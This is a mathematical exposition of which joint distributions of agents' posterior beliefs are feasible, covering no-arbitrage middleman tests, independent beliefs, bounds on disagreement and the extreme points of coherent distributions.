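Both agents' beliefs average 1/2. But agent 2 believes 0.6 exactly when agent 1 believes 0.2 or 0.6, and agent 1's belief averages only 0.4 on those occasions. A middleman could buy from agent 1 at 0.2 and 0.6 and sell to agent 2 at 0.6, matching every purchase with a sale. The purchases would cost 0.2 on average and the sales would bring in 0.3, for a riskless profit of 0.1. The distribution is therefore infeasible.

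Checking only intervals would miss this, because any interval that contains 0.2 and 0.6 also contains 0.4. If the middleman buys from agent 1 at all three beliefs, the purchases cost 0.3 on average, which uses up the profit. Each agent has few enough beliefs here to check every pair of intervals, and every pair satisfies the inequalities.

Burdzy and Pitman note that checking finite unions of intervals is enough. But for a distribution with finitely many beliefs, the linear program is simpler. In this example, agent 2's belief is 0.6 in only two of the four pairs. Agent 1's beliefs require the probabilities that these pairs occur with state 1 to be $0.2/4 = 0.05$ and $0.6/4 = 0.15$, which sum to 0.2, but agent 2's belief requires them to sum to $0.6/2 = 0.3$.

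## Three or more agents, and independent beliefs

Three agents each see a different one of three fair coin tosses, and the state is 1 if at least two coins land heads. An agent who sees heads then assigns probability 3/4 to state 1, and an agent who sees tails assigns it 1/4. The coins are independent, so the agents' beliefs are too. He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz (2021), in *Private Private Information*, use this example to show that each agent's signal can be informative about the state but uninformative about the other agents' signals.

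Suppose there are four agents, each with a belief of 3/4 or 1/4, equally likely and independent of the others. Any three of them could hold such beliefs, but all four cannot, so checking agents in pairs or threes is not enough to show that a joint distribution of beliefs is possible. Each agent considers the false state more likely a quarter of the time, so the average number of agents who are wrong must be 1. But independent beliefs split three to one with probability 1/2 and two to two with probability 3/8. Whatever the state, the number wrong is at least the size of the smaller side, so its average is at least $1/2 + 2 \times 3/8 = 5/4$, which contradicts the required average of 1.

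### A middleman with many customers

The middleman from the previous section can test any number of agents at once. The contract again pays 1 if the state is 1 and nothing otherwise. When agent $i$ believes $x_i$, the middleman sells them $a_i(x_i)$ contracts at a price of $x_i$ each, or buys from them if $a_i(x_i)$ is negative.

The middleman takes in $\sum_i x_i\,a_i(x_i)$ and ends up owing $\sum_i a_i(x_i)$ contracts. The worst outcome is state 1 if this total is positive and state 0 if it is negative. As with two agents, correct beliefs leave no room for a guaranteed profit, so every feasible distribution satisfies

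$$E\Big[\sum_i x_i\,a_i(x_i)\Big] \le E\Big[\max\Big(0,\, \sum_i a_i(x_i)\Big)\Big].$$

Arieli and colleagues also prove the converse, so a joint distribution is feasible exactly when no bounded trading scheme violates this inequality. The theorem needs no separate condition on the prior, because the middleman can already profit from any two agents whose average beliefs differ.

In the four-agent example, the middleman sells one contract to every agent who believes 3/4 and buys one from every agent who believes 1/4. This brings in 1 on average, while the worst-case payout averages only 3/4.

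For finitely many beliefs, Morris proves the converse with the minimax theorem for zero-sum games. In the game, an opponent chooses the probability of state 1 for each combination of beliefs, and the middleman chooses the trades. If the distribution is infeasible, every choice by the opponent makes some agent's belief wrong. For example, when that agent believes 0.6, the state might be 1 only half the time. A middleman who knew the opponent's choice could then profit by trading with that agent only when the agent holds that belief. By the minimax theorem, the middleman also has a single scheme that profits against every choice, including the worst state for each combination of beliefs, so this scheme violates the inequality.

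The linear program for two agents extends to larger groups, but it grows quickly. With six agents and ten possible beliefs each, it has a million unknowns.

### Three uniform beliefs

Suppose three agents have independent beliefs, each uniform on $[0,1]$. Any two of them could hold such beliefs, by a construction given below. To test all three, let the middleman sell one contract to each agent whose belief is above 2/3 and buy one from each agent whose belief is below 1/3. For each agent, sales bring in 5/18 on average and purchases cost 1/18, so the middleman takes in an average of $3 \times 4/18 = 6/9$ across the three agents.

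The worst-case payout depends on how many more contracts the middleman sells than buys:

| Net contracts sold | Probability | Worst-case payout |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/27 | 3 |
| 2 | 3/27 | 2 |
| 1 | 6/27 | 1 |
| 0 or fewer | 17/27 | 0 |

The average payout is at most 15/27, or 5/9, which leaves the middleman a profit of at least 1/9. The distribution is therefore infeasible. With only two agents, the middleman takes in 4/9 under the same scheme and may pay out as much as 4/9, so no profit is guaranteed.

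This scheme sometimes buys from an agent and sometimes sells to the same agent. With two agents, the middleman never needs to do that. He can choose one agent to sell to and one to buy from, and then decide at which beliefs to trade a single contract. With three agents, trades of this kind are not enough. Suppose each agent believes 3/14, 1/2 or 11/14 with equal probability, independently of the others. If the middleman must fix in advance whether to buy from or sell to each agent, no scheme guarantees a profit. One scheme comes close by selling to agents 1 and 2 when they believe 11/14 and buying from agent 3 when agent 3 believes 3/14 or 1/2. It takes in 2/7 but risks 8/27, which is slightly more. A middleman who instead sells to any agent who believes 11/14 and buys from any agent who believes 3/14 takes in 4/7 and risks only 5/9.

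With two agents, one can split any scheme into layers of all-or-nothing trades. The scheme's worst-case payout is the sum of the payouts of its layers, so if the scheme guarantees a profit, at least one layer does too. With three agents, contracts bought in one layer can cover contracts sold in another, so a scheme can guarantee a profit even if none of its layers does.

### Two agents with independent beliefs

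Kevin He and colleagues call information *private private* if the agents' signals are independent, so that no agent learns anything about the others' signals from their own. A designer may want this to protect confidentiality, or may have no choice. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a hint about the opponent's next move would give a player an advantage that the opponent would not accept.

Two agents can have independent beliefs that are each uniform on $[0,1]$. Suppose $s_1$ and $s_2$ are drawn independently and uniformly from $[0,1]$, each agent $i$ sees only $s_i$, and the state is 1 if $s_1 + s_2 > 1$. Given $s_1$, the state is 1 if $s_2 > 1 - s_1$, which has probability $s_1$. Agent 1's belief is therefore $s_1$ and, by symmetry, agent 2's is $s_2$.

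Arieli and colleagues prove that two agents can hold independent beliefs that each follow a given distribution symmetric around 1/2 exactly when that distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of the uniform distribution. The uniform is therefore the most spread out symmetric distribution they can share. A designer can produce any such contraction by starting from the triangle and giving each agent a coarser or noisier report of their own number.

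To see that nothing else is feasible, let $m$ be the average of the highest share $q$ of beliefs. By symmetry, the lowest share $q$ averages $1-m$. Suppose the middleman sells a contract to agent 1 when their belief is in the highest share, and buys one from agent 2 when their belief is in the lowest. The middleman sells without buying with probability $q(1-q)$, so feasibility requires

$$qm - q(1-m) \le q(1-q), \qquad \text{or} \quad m \le 1 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

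The right-hand side is the mean of the top fraction $q$ of a uniform distribution. Since the inequality holds for every $q$ and the means are equal, the distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of the uniform one. For two possible beliefs, the limit is again 1/4 and 3/4.

He and colleagues extend the result to agents with different distributions and to any prior. Suppose agent 1's belief $x$ has a given distribution, and agent 2 is to learn as much as possible while the two beliefs stay independent. Let agent 2 receive a certain message with probability $q$, whatever agent 1 believes. When agent 1 believes $x$, the state is 1 with probability $x$, so state 1 and the message occur together with probability at most $\min(x,q)$. Averaged over agent 1's beliefs, this probability is at most $E[\min(x,q)]$.

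One rule reaches this limit for every $q$ at once. When agent 1's belief is $x$, agent 2 sees a number $t$ drawn uniformly from $[1-x,\,1]$ if the state is 1 and from $[0,\,1-x]$ if it is 0. Whatever $x$ is, $t$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, so it reveals nothing about agent 1's belief. The probability that $t \ge 1-q$ and the state is 1 is exactly $E[\min(x,q)]$. Kevin He and colleagues call the resulting distribution of agent 2's beliefs the *conjugate* of agent 1's. Two distributions can belong to agents with independent beliefs exactly when the second is a mean-preserving contraction of the conjugate of the first.

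The rule has a practical use when agent 1's signal is a fact that must stay secret. Suppose a recommender knows whether a job applicant is qualified and whether they belong to group A or group B, and must not reveal the group. Of 80 applicants, half are qualified, and three quarters of the qualified ones are in group A, against one quarter of the others. The best recommendation sorts them as follows:

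| Report | Qualified, A | Qualified, B | Unqualified, A | Unqualified, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Qualified" | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| "Unqualified" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| "No comment" | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Half the applicants behind each report are in group A, as in the whole pool. The employer learns the truth about half the applicants and nothing about the rest. For a binary state, He and colleagues prove that every employer would choose this recommendation over any other that keeps the group secret, whatever decision they face. With three states, different employers may prefer different recommendations.

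### How much a larger group can know

As the number of agents grows, independent beliefs must become less informative. Code the state $Y$ as 0 or 1, with prior probability $p$ of state 1. Because $x_i$ is the conditional average of $Y$ given agent $i$'s signal, the covariance of $Y$ and $x_i$ equals the variance of $x_i$. If the beliefs are independent, then

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(Y - \sum_i x_i\Big) = p(1-p) - \sum_i \operatorname{Var}(x_i).$$

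A variance cannot be negative, so the variances of the agents' beliefs add up to at most $p(1-p)$. He et al. prove a version of this bound for any finite number of states. Therefore, for any non-constant distribution, there is a limit to how many agents can have independent beliefs with that distribution, as Arieli et al. had found for a binary state.

Uniform beliefs have variance 1/12, so at a prior of 1/2 the bound allows at most three agents. With three, the variance of $Y - \sum_i x_i$ would be zero, so $Y$ would always equal $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1$. But $Y$ is 0 or 1 and that sum is usually neither, which is a second proof that three uniform beliefs are impossible.

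He and colleagues compare independent signals to slices of a pie. If entropy measures uncertainty about the state, the entropy reductions from the agents' signals cannot add up to more than the entropy of the prior. For a binary state, they add up to strictly less if at least two agents learn anything. For a state with more values, they can add up to the full entropy of the prior. If the state consists of two independent coin tosses, for example, each agent can learn the result of one.

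Arieli and Babichenko (2022), in *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs*, find the exact limit when each agent independently believes $a$ or $1-a$ with equal probability. The errors in the four-agent example explain the answer. Each agent is wrong with probability $a$, so $a$ must be at least the expected share of agents on the smaller side of the split:

| Number of agents | Lowest possible $a$ | Highest possible belief |
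|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.313 | 0.688 |
| 6 or 7 | 0.344 | 0.656 |
| 100 or 101 | 0.460 | 0.540 |

For large $n$, the highest possible belief is about $1/2 + 1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$. Adding an agent to an even-sized group does not lower this maximum, so the third coin-tosser could be as well informed as either of the first two.

### When names don't matter

This limit comes from a more general result about populations. Suppose an analyst sees how many people hold each belief, but not who holds it. The prior is 1/2, and everyone's belief is either 1/4 or 3/4. In state 1, each person holds belief 3/4 with probability 3/4, so the share of people with that belief must average 3/4. In state 0, the share must average 1/4. A distribution of this share is therefore feasible only if it can be split into two halves, one averaging 3/4 and the other 1/4. This is possible when the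 overall average is 1/2 and the lowest half of the distribution averages at most 1/4.

Arieli and Babichenko prove that this condition is also sufficient. The designer draws the share of people who will get the high signal from the half of the distribution that belongs to the true state, then chooses those people at random. For nine people, the number who believe 3/4 can be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 9, because the lowest half of the shares averages 2/9. It cannot be equally likely to take any value from 1 to 8, because the lowest half would then average 5/18.

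The general theorem allows any finite number of states and any set of beliefs. Applying the same weights as for one agent to the overall average distribution of beliefs gives the average distribution in each state. The distribution of population profiles is feasible exactly when it is a mean-preserving spread of those state-by-state averages. The test gets harder as the number of different beliefs grows, but not as the population grows.

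An analyst who knows the name of the agent holding each belief can sometimes rule out more distributions. Suppose three agents' beliefs are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3 half the time, and 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 otherwise. Agent 1 then holds belief 1/3 exactly when agent 3 holds belief 2/3, which is impossible. Without names, the analyst sees only that one or two of the three agents hold belief 2/3, with equal probability, and the designer can produce that by choosing at random which agent's belief differs from the other two. If the agents' beliefs are independent and have the same distribution, names add nothing, because any two profiles with the same number of agents at each belief are equally likely. The test for populations is then exact for named agents too, which gives the limits in the table above.

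### Different information behind the same beliefs

A joint distribution of beliefs need not determine how often each combination of beliefs occurs in each state, as the earlier example of two independent beliefs of 2/3 or 1/3 showed. Even if we know these frequencies, we may not know what the agents could work out together. For example, two agents who always believe 1/2 may have learned nothing, or each may have seen the result of a different fair coin flip, with the state equal to 1 exactly when the results match. In the second case, neither agent alone learns anything about the state, but together they can determine it.

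He and colleagues connect such ambiguity to wasted information. They show that any independent beliefs can come from independent uniform numbers that together determine the state, as in the triangle. For a binary state, the information structure is then the region where the state is 1, within a square for two agents or a cube with one dimension per agent for more. An agent's belief after seeing their number is the share of the corresponding slice that lies in the region. If two different regions gave every agent the same beliefs, the designer could toss a coin to decide which to use. The agents' numbers would then sometimes not determine the state, and the designer could tell one agent more about it without revealing anything about the others' numbers. He and colleagues prove that independent signals use all the available information exactly when they come from a region that the agents' beliefs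 determine uniquely.

The triangle is such a region, and so is majority rule with three coins. More generally, a region qualifies if we can assign each agent's number a bounded score so that the state is 1 whenever the scores add up to at least zero. Every qualifying region has this form when there are two agents, but with three or more there are others, and mathematicians have no simple list of them.

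### More than two states

Morris extends the middleman's test to any finite number of states, again for finitely many beliefs. The middleman now offers each agent a bet $b_i(\theta)$, the amount the agent receives in state $\theta$, which is negative if the agent pays. Each bet must have an expected value of zero under the belief of the agent who takes it. The joint distribution of full beliefs is feasible exactly when

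$$E\Big[\max_\theta \sum_i b_i(\theta)\Big] \ge 0$$

for every way of matching such bets to beliefs. If the inequality fails, the middleman receives money on average even if the worst state occurs every time. With two states, every zero-value bet amounts to buying or selling some number of contracts at the agent's own price, so the condition becomes the earlier one.

Lang (2023), in *A Belief-Based Characterization of Reduced-Form Auctions*, finds a simpler test for agents who hold beliefs about different events, exactly one of which will happen. In a card game with one winner, for instance, let $x_i$ be player $i$'s belief that they will win. The average beliefs must add up to 1, and for any sets of beliefs $C_i$,

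$$\sum_i E[x_i; C_i] \le P(\text{at least one } x_i \text{ is in } C_i).$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the winner's belief was in the winner's set, which requires at least one player's belief to be in that player's set. Suppose three players have independent beliefs about their chances of winning, each equal to 2/3 or 0 with equal probability. The average beliefs add up to 1, but with probability 1/8 all three players are certain of losing, although one must win. If each $C_i$ contains only 2/3, the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is 7/8.

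Lang derives the test from a result in auction theory. An auction's *reduced form* gives each bidder's chance of winning at each possible valuation. Border's theorem identifies the reduced forms that some rule for choosing the winner can produce. If we treat the winner as the state and each bidder's valuation as a signal, a bidder's chance of winning is their posterior belief that they will win, so the two problems are the same. With two bidders, one wins exactly when the other loses, and Lang's test reduces to the one for two agents and a binary state. With three or more, beliefs about separate events are a different problem from beliefs about a common event. Lang notes that beliefs about a common event cannot be too negatively related, while beliefs about separate events cannot be too positively related.

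He and colleagues relate independent beliefs about a common event to collective decisions. If committee members have independent opinions and a rule turns them into a decision, each member's opinion is a signal about the decision. With three members, each equally likely to be for or against a proposal, majority rule gives each member their preferred outcome three quarters of the time. No rule can do that for four members, for the same reason that four agents cannot have independent beliefs that are each either 3/4 or 1/4.

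### Joint posterior means

If the state is a number between 0 and 1 and the prior is not specified, the feasible joint distributions of posterior means are the same as the feasible joint distributions of beliefs about a binary state. Any information structure for a state $Y$ can be turned into one for a binary state by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability $Y$ and setting the new state to 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Each agent's belief in heads then equals their posterior mean for $Y$.

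Specifying the prior further restricts which joint distributions of posterior means are possible. Suppose $Y$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, and we want two agents to have independent posterior means, each equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4. Either agent alone could have these means, and two agents could hold such beliefs independently about a binary state. But here an agent's posterior mean can be 1/4 with probability 1/2 only if the agent learns whether $Y$ is in the lower half of the interval. Both agents would then learn the same thing, so their posterior means would always be equal and could not be independent.

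The middleman can detect this too, with a contract that pays $Y$. If the middleman owes $S$ contracts, the average payout is largest when the highest states occur with the highest values of $S$. If two agents have independent means, each equally likely to be $1/2 - d$ or $1/2 + d$, the middleman can sell one contract to each agent with the high mean and buy one from each agent with the low mean. These trades bring in $2d$ on average, and $S$ is 2 or −2 with probability 1/4 each. In the worst case, $S$ is 2 in the top quarter of states, which averages 7/8, and −2 in the bottom quarter, which averages 1/8. The average payout is then $\tfrac14 \times 2 \times \tfrac78 - \tfrac14 \times 2 \times \tfrac18 = \tfrac38$. Since $2d$ cannot exceed this, $d$ can be at most 3/16.

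The designer can reach this limit with posterior means of 5/16 and 11/16. Both agents get the high signal in the top quarter of states and the low signal in the bottom quarter. In between, a coin toss decides which agent gets the high signal, and the other gets the low one. When there are finitely many posterior means, the minimax argument shows that a joint distribution is feasible for a given prior if and only if no trading scheme guarantees a profit against the worst pairing.

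## How far apart agents' beliefs can be

The feasibility tests check one joint distribution of beliefs at a time. To find how much two agents can disagree, we maximize a measure of disagreement over all the distributions that pass, and the answer depends on which measure we choose.

### The chance of a large gap

Suppose two agents share a prior of 1/2 about a binary state, and a designer wants their beliefs to end up at least 0.8 apart as often as possible. The designer rolls a die that the agents cannot see and informs each of them privately:

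| Die | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a wrong hint | the truth |
| 2 | the truth | a wrong hint |
| 3 to 6 | a right hint | a right hint |

An agent who gets the truth knows it is true. An agent who gets a hint is told a state but not whether the hint is right. Each agent gets a hint on five of the six faces, and the hint is right on four of those five, so the agent gives the named state a probability of 0.8. If the die shows 1 or 2, one agent is certain of the true state, while the other gets a wrong hint and gives the true state a probability of 0.2. Their beliefs are therefore 0.8 apart with probability 1/3.

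No information structure does better. Cichomski and Osękowski (2022), in *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents*, credit Krzysztof Burdzy and Soumik Pal with the general limit. For any gap $\delta$ above 1/2, and whatever the prior,

$$P(|x_1 - x_2| \ge \delta) \le \frac{2(1-\delta)}{2-\delta}.$$

To reach this limit at a prior of 1/2, the designer misleads each agent with probability $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$ instead of 1/6. The limit doesn't apply to gaps of 1/2 or less, because the designer can tell one agent the state and the other nothing, which always leaves their beliefs exactly 1/2 apart. The highest possible probability of a gap of at least $\delta$ drops from 1 to about 2/3 as $\delta$ rises past 1/2.

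A slightly weaker bound has a short proof. If two agents' beliefs are at least $\delta$ apart, then at least one of them gives the true state a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. For an agent who updates correctly, this happens with probability at most $1-\delta$. There are two agents, so the probability of such a gap is at most $2(1-\delta)$. For a gap of 0.8, this bound is 0.4, while the stronger one is 1/3.

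Burdzy and Pitman sharpen the argument by looking at overlaps. Let $G$ be the event that agent 1 believes $x$, and $H$ the event that agent 2 believes $y$. The state is 1 in a share $x$ of $G$ and a share $y$ of $H$. Any overlap between the two events counts towards both shares and pulls them together, so if $x$ and $y$ are at least $\delta$ apart, the overlap makes up at most $1-\delta$ of the two events combined. Rearranging gives

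$$P(G \cap H) \le \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}\,\big[P(G) + P(H)\big].$$

If each belief belongs to at most one such pair, we can add up these inequalities. The probabilities $P(G)$ add up to at most 1, and so do the probabilities $P(H)$, which gives the limit. The proof is harder when a belief is far from several of the other agent's beliefs, and Burdzy and Pal needed a long series of reductions to handle that case.

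The die structure is an equal mixture of two simpler structures. In the first, which Burdzy and Pitman describe, the prior is 2/3. When the state is 1, both agents hold a belief of 0.8, and when it is 0, one agent chosen at random holds a belief of 0.8 and the other a belief of 0. This *three-pair structure* also puts the beliefs 0.8 apart with probability 1/3. The second structure is its mirror image, with the states swapped and a prior of 1/3. A designer can reach the limit from any prior between 1/3 and 2/3 by changing the proportions of the mixture.

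If the agents' beliefs must also be independent of each other, Burdzy and Pitman conjecture that the probability of a gap of at least $\delta$ cannot exceed $2\delta(1-\delta)$. For a gap of 0.8 this limit is 0.32, only slightly lower than without independence. It is reached when each agent independently believes 0.8 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and the state is 1 exactly when both believe 0.8. *Maximal Spread of Coherent Distributions* (Cichomski, 2020) proves the conjecture for a class of distributions built from decreasing step functions.

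### More than two agents

With six agents, the designer can assign each agent one face of the die. When an agent's face comes up, that agent gets a wrong hint, the next agent in line gets the truth, and everyone else gets a correct hint. The highest and lowest beliefs are then always exactly 0.8 apart.

For $n$ agents and a gap above 1/2, Cichomski and Osękowski prove that the probability that some two agents are at least $\delta$ apart can be as high as

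$$\min\Big(1,\; \frac{n(1-\delta)}{2-\delta}\Big)$$

and no higher. The die shows where the formula comes from. Every wrong hint requires four right ones, to keep hints 80 percent reliable, and one agent who knows the truth, to create the gap. One agent in six can therefore be misled at a time. For a general gap, each misled agent requires $1/(1-\delta)$ agents on the right side, counted across all draws, and solving for the number misled gives the formula.

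Cichomski and Osękowski use dynamic programming to prove that a designer gains nothing by making the misled agent even more wrong so that the other need not be certain. This holds even though the other agent would then sometimes be wrong too, and those mistakes could create further gaps.

They also report the largest possible average gap between the highest and lowest beliefs:

| Agents | Largest average gap |
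|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | $2-\sqrt2$, about 0.586 |
| 4 | $7/2 - 2\sqrt2$, about 0.672 |
| $n \ge 5$ | $(n-2)/(n-1)$ |

From five agents on, a fair draw with one outcome per agent reaches the maximum, and the gap is the same every time.

### Beliefs as points on a sphere

A *polarising sender* chooses what two agents learn and gets a higher payoff the further apart their beliefs are. If the payoff is the squared distance between the beliefs, the sender's problem can be solved geometrically.

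Let the state $Y$ be 0 or 1, let $p$ be the prior probability of state 1, and let $x_i$ be agent $i$'s belief. We can treat $Y-p$, $x_1-p$ and $x_2-p$ as vectors, with variance as squared length and covariance as inner product, so uncorrelated quantities are at right angles. Agent $i$'s error, $Y-x_i$, is uncorrelated with everything the agent knows, including $x_i$ itself, so $x_i$ is the *orthogonal projection* of the state onto the quantities the agent knows.

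The vectors $x_i - p$ and $Y - x_i$ are therefore the legs of a right triangle with hypotenuse $Y - p$. By Thales's theorem, $x_i$ is on the sphere that has this hypotenuse as its diameter. All possible beliefs are on this sphere. An uninformed agent's belief is at $p$, and a fully informed agent's belief is at the opposite end of the diameter, $Y$.

Two points on a sphere cannot be further apart than its diameter, whose squared length is the variance of the state. Hence

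$$E[(x_1-x_2)^2] \le p(1-p).$$

Arieli and colleagues proved this bound and pointed out that the sender reaches it by telling one agent the state and the other nothing. Cichomski found the same kind of argument independently. This is essentially the only way to reach the bound. The beliefs must satisfy $x_1 + x_2 = Y + p$ to be at opposite ends of a diameter. If one agent's belief were strictly between 0 and $p$ in state 1, the other agent's belief would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. An agent with such a belief would therefore know that the state is 0, and the belief would have to be 0. By the same reasoning, no belief lies strictly between $p$ and 1, so the sender can only choose, perhaps at random, which agent to inform.

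The same approach limits how negatively the beliefs can be related. For any number $a$, the average of $[(x_1 - p) + (x_2 - p) - a(Y-p)]^2$ is at least zero. Expanding the square, and using the fact that the covariance of $Y$ and $x_i$ equals the variance of $x_i$, we get

$$a\,E[(x_1-x_2)^2] \le (1-a)\,E[(x_1+x_2-2p)^2] + a^2p(1-p).$$

Setting $a=1$ gives the bound on the squared distance again. With $a = 1/2$, the two expectations combine into a multiple of the covariance, and the inequality becomes

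$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_1,x_2) \ge -\frac{p(1-p)}{8}.$$

At a prior of 1/2, the covariance is therefore at least −1/32. To reach this value, the beliefs must add up to 5/4 in state 1 and 3/4 in state 0. Arieli and colleagues give a distribution with four pairs that does so:

| Agent 1's belief | Agent 2's belief | State | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/8 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
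| 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |

Agent 1 takes a test that is right three quarters of the time. Agent 2 learns the state when the test is wrong and learns nothing otherwise.

The correlation here is −1/2, but Burdzy and Pitman note that correlation can be arbitrarily close to −1. In the three-pair structure, this happens when the higher belief is close to 0, so neither agent's belief moves much.

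### Covariance at other priors

The bound of $-p(1-p)/8$ holds at every prior, but it is not always within reach. Kravchenko (2024), in *Coherent distributions*, found the lowest possible covariance for each prior:

$$\min \operatorname{Cov}(x_1,x_2) = \begin{cases} -\left(\dfrac{p(1-p)}{1+p}\right)^2 & \text{if } p < 1/3,\\[2ex] -\dfrac{p(1-p)}{8} & \text{if } 1/3 \le p \le 2/3,\\[2ex] -\left(\dfrac{p(1-p)}{2-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } p > 2/3. \end{cases}$$

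The sphere's bound cannot be reached when $p < 1/3$. Reaching it would require the two agents' beliefs to add up to $3p/2$ in state 0 and $3p/2 + 1/2$ in state 1. Both sums are below 1, and beliefs cannot be negative, so neither agent can ever be certain of state 1. But an agent with a belief above $3p/2$ would have to be certain of state 1, because in state 0 the other agent's belief would be negative. So every belief is at most $3p/2$. Since $3p/2$ is less than 1/2, two such beliefs cannot add up to the $3p/2 + 1/2$ required in state 1. The geometric argument does not rule this case out because it allows any vector on the sphere, without requiring beliefs to stay between 0 and 1.

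When the prior $p$ is below 1/3, the best choice is the three-pair structure whose higher belief is $2p/(1+p)$. At a prior of 0.1, this belief is about 0.18 and the covariance is about −0.0067, compared with −0.0113 from the sphere.

### When informing one agent stops being best

Suppose the polarising sender's payoff is $|x_1-x_2|^\alpha$ and the prior is 1/2. The higher the power $\alpha$, the more the sender prefers occasional wide gaps to frequent moderate ones.

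If the sender informs only one agent, the gap is always 1/2 and the payoff is $2^{-\alpha}$. For powers up to 2, the bound on the squared distance shows that this is the maximum, since Jensen's inequality gives

$$E\big[|x_1-x_2|^\alpha\big] \le \Big(E\big[(x_1-x_2)^2\big]\Big)^{\alpha/2} \le 2^{-\alpha}.$$

The alternative is to use hints, as in the die example. The beliefs are then $\delta$ apart with probability $2(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$ and equal otherwise, and the sender can choose the best $\delta$ for each power:

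| Power $\alpha$ | Payoff from informing one agent | Best gap with hints | Probability of that gap | Payoff from hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.227 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.171 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.116 |

Informing one agent and giving hints yield the same payoff at a power of about 2.2575. Kravchenko proves that informing one agent is optimal below this power and that giving hints is optimal above it. Itai Arieli, Yakov Babichenko and Fedor Sandomirskiy had already proved the result for the lower range in 2023. When the optimal policy switches to hints, the gap between the agents' beliefs goes from always being 1/2 to being 0.74 about 41 percent of the time.

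Kravchenko found the hint structure by solving the problem numerically on a grid of beliefs and guessing the pattern. The proof of optimality uses linear programming duality and relies on a numerical computer check for its last inequality.

Fixing the prior at 1/2 doesn't lower the maximum the sender can reach, because any structure has a mirror image with the same gaps between beliefs, and an equal mixture of the two has a prior of 1/2. For other priors, the maximum is known for some powers of the gap. Burdzy and Pitman show that with prior $p$ the average gap is at most $2p(1-p)$, which the sender again reaches by informing one agent.

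For very high powers $\alpha$, the maximum is close to $2/(e\alpha)$, which *Coherent distributions on the square* (Cichomski and Osękowski, 2023) showed before Kravchenko's formula appeared. The payoff from informing only one agent falls much faster, halving each time the power increases by 1.

### Extreme points with many pairs of beliefs

A sender whose payoff depends only on the two agents' beliefs always has an optimum among the extreme points of the feasible set. The optima above are simple, and Burdzy and Pitman conjectured that all extreme points are simple in the sense that each agent has at most two possible beliefs, which allows at most four pairs of beliefs.

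They left the prior free, which affects the count. With a free prior, the six-pair hint structure is a mixture of two three-pair structures, so it is not extreme. At a power of 3, those two structures have priors of about 0.65 and 0.35. If the prior must be 1/2, the same six pairs form an extreme point, because only an equal mixture of the two structures has that prior.

Arieli and colleagues refuted the conjecture with an extreme point that has infinitely many pairs, and Theodore Zhu independently found others. In Arieli and colleagues' example, the designer draws a whole number $K$, which equals $k$ with probability $2/3^k$ in state 0 and $1/2^k$ in state 1. In state 0, both agents hear $K$. In state 1, agent 2 hears $K$ but agent 1 hears $K+1$. The possible pairs of messages form a chain:

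$$(1,1),\ (2,1),\ (2,2),\ (3,2),\ (3,3),\ \dots$$

Each pair of messages shares one agent's message with the next pair. At a prior of 1/2, agent 1's beliefs after hearing 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 9/13 and 27/35, and agent 2's beliefs after hearing 1 and 2 are 3/7 and 9/17. Agent 1 is certain of state 0 after hearing 1, so the state is 0 for the first pair. Agent 2's belief of 3/7 then determines the state and relative probability of the second pair, agent 1's belief of 9/13 does the same for the third, and so on. The beliefs therefore determine every probability, so the distribution is not a mixture of others.

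Cichomski and Osękowski turned this reasoning into an exact test for two agents when the prior is free. We divide the joint distribution into the part that occurs in state 1 and the part that occurs in state 0. The distribution is an extreme point exactly when

- only one such division is consistent with the agents' beliefs, and
- no portion of the two parts is consistent with the beliefs on its own, apart from a scaled-down copy of the whole.

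They use the test to prove that the pairs in a finite extreme point never form a closed loop whose steps alternate between changing agent 1's belief and changing agent 2's. So if the agents have $m$ and $n$ possible beliefs, an extreme point has at most $m+n-1$ pairs. But the test is hard to apply directly, and there is still no simple list of extreme points.

With one agent, a limit of extreme points of the feasible set is always extreme, but Arieli and colleagues show that this can fail with two. They move the beliefs in their chain closer together until the agents agree in the limit. Agents who always agree are like a single agent, so their distribution can be extreme only if it has at most two beliefs, and this limit has more.

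### Extreme points with no atoms

An *atom* is a pair of beliefs that has positive probability. Arieli and colleagues showed that every extreme point is concentrated on a set of zero area in the square of possible pairs. This doesn't guarantee that it has atoms, because a curve also has zero area and a distribution can be spread along a curve without any. They asked whether an extreme point could have no atoms.

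Cichomski and Osękowski (2023), in *On the existence of extreme coherent distributions with no atoms*, construct such a distribution. For a number $r$ between 0 and 1, they use the *tent map*, $t(x) = 2\min(x,\, r-x)$, which rises from 0 to $r$ and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to $r$. In state 1, both agents believe $x$. In state 0, agent 1 believes $x$ and agent 2 believes $t(x)$. Before scaling the total probability to 1, the density at $x$ is $x/(1-x)$ in state 1 and 1 in state 0.

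An agent 1 who believes $x$ is correct, because the state-1 share of the density at $x$ is

$$\frac{x/(1-x)}{x/(1-x) + 1} = x.$$

Agent 2 is correct for the same reason. The tent map stretches each half of the interval to twice its length and lays one on top of the other, so a uniform density stays uniform.

The distribution is extreme because no part of it can be consistent on its own. In the sequence of beliefs $x$, $t(x)$, $t(t(x))$ and so on, each link fixes the relative probability of the next, as in the chain of messages. These links connect the whole distribution because the tent map is *ergodic*, which means that one cannot divide the interval into two sets of positive length that the map keeps separate.

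### Exposed points and ladders

An extreme point is *exposed* if it is the unique optimum for some continuous payoff. An extreme point need not be exposed. On the outline of a running track, the points where the straights meet the curves are extreme but not exposed, because any straight line that touches the track there also touches it along the whole straight. In persuasion, a sender with a continuous payoff never has to use an extreme point that isn't exposed.

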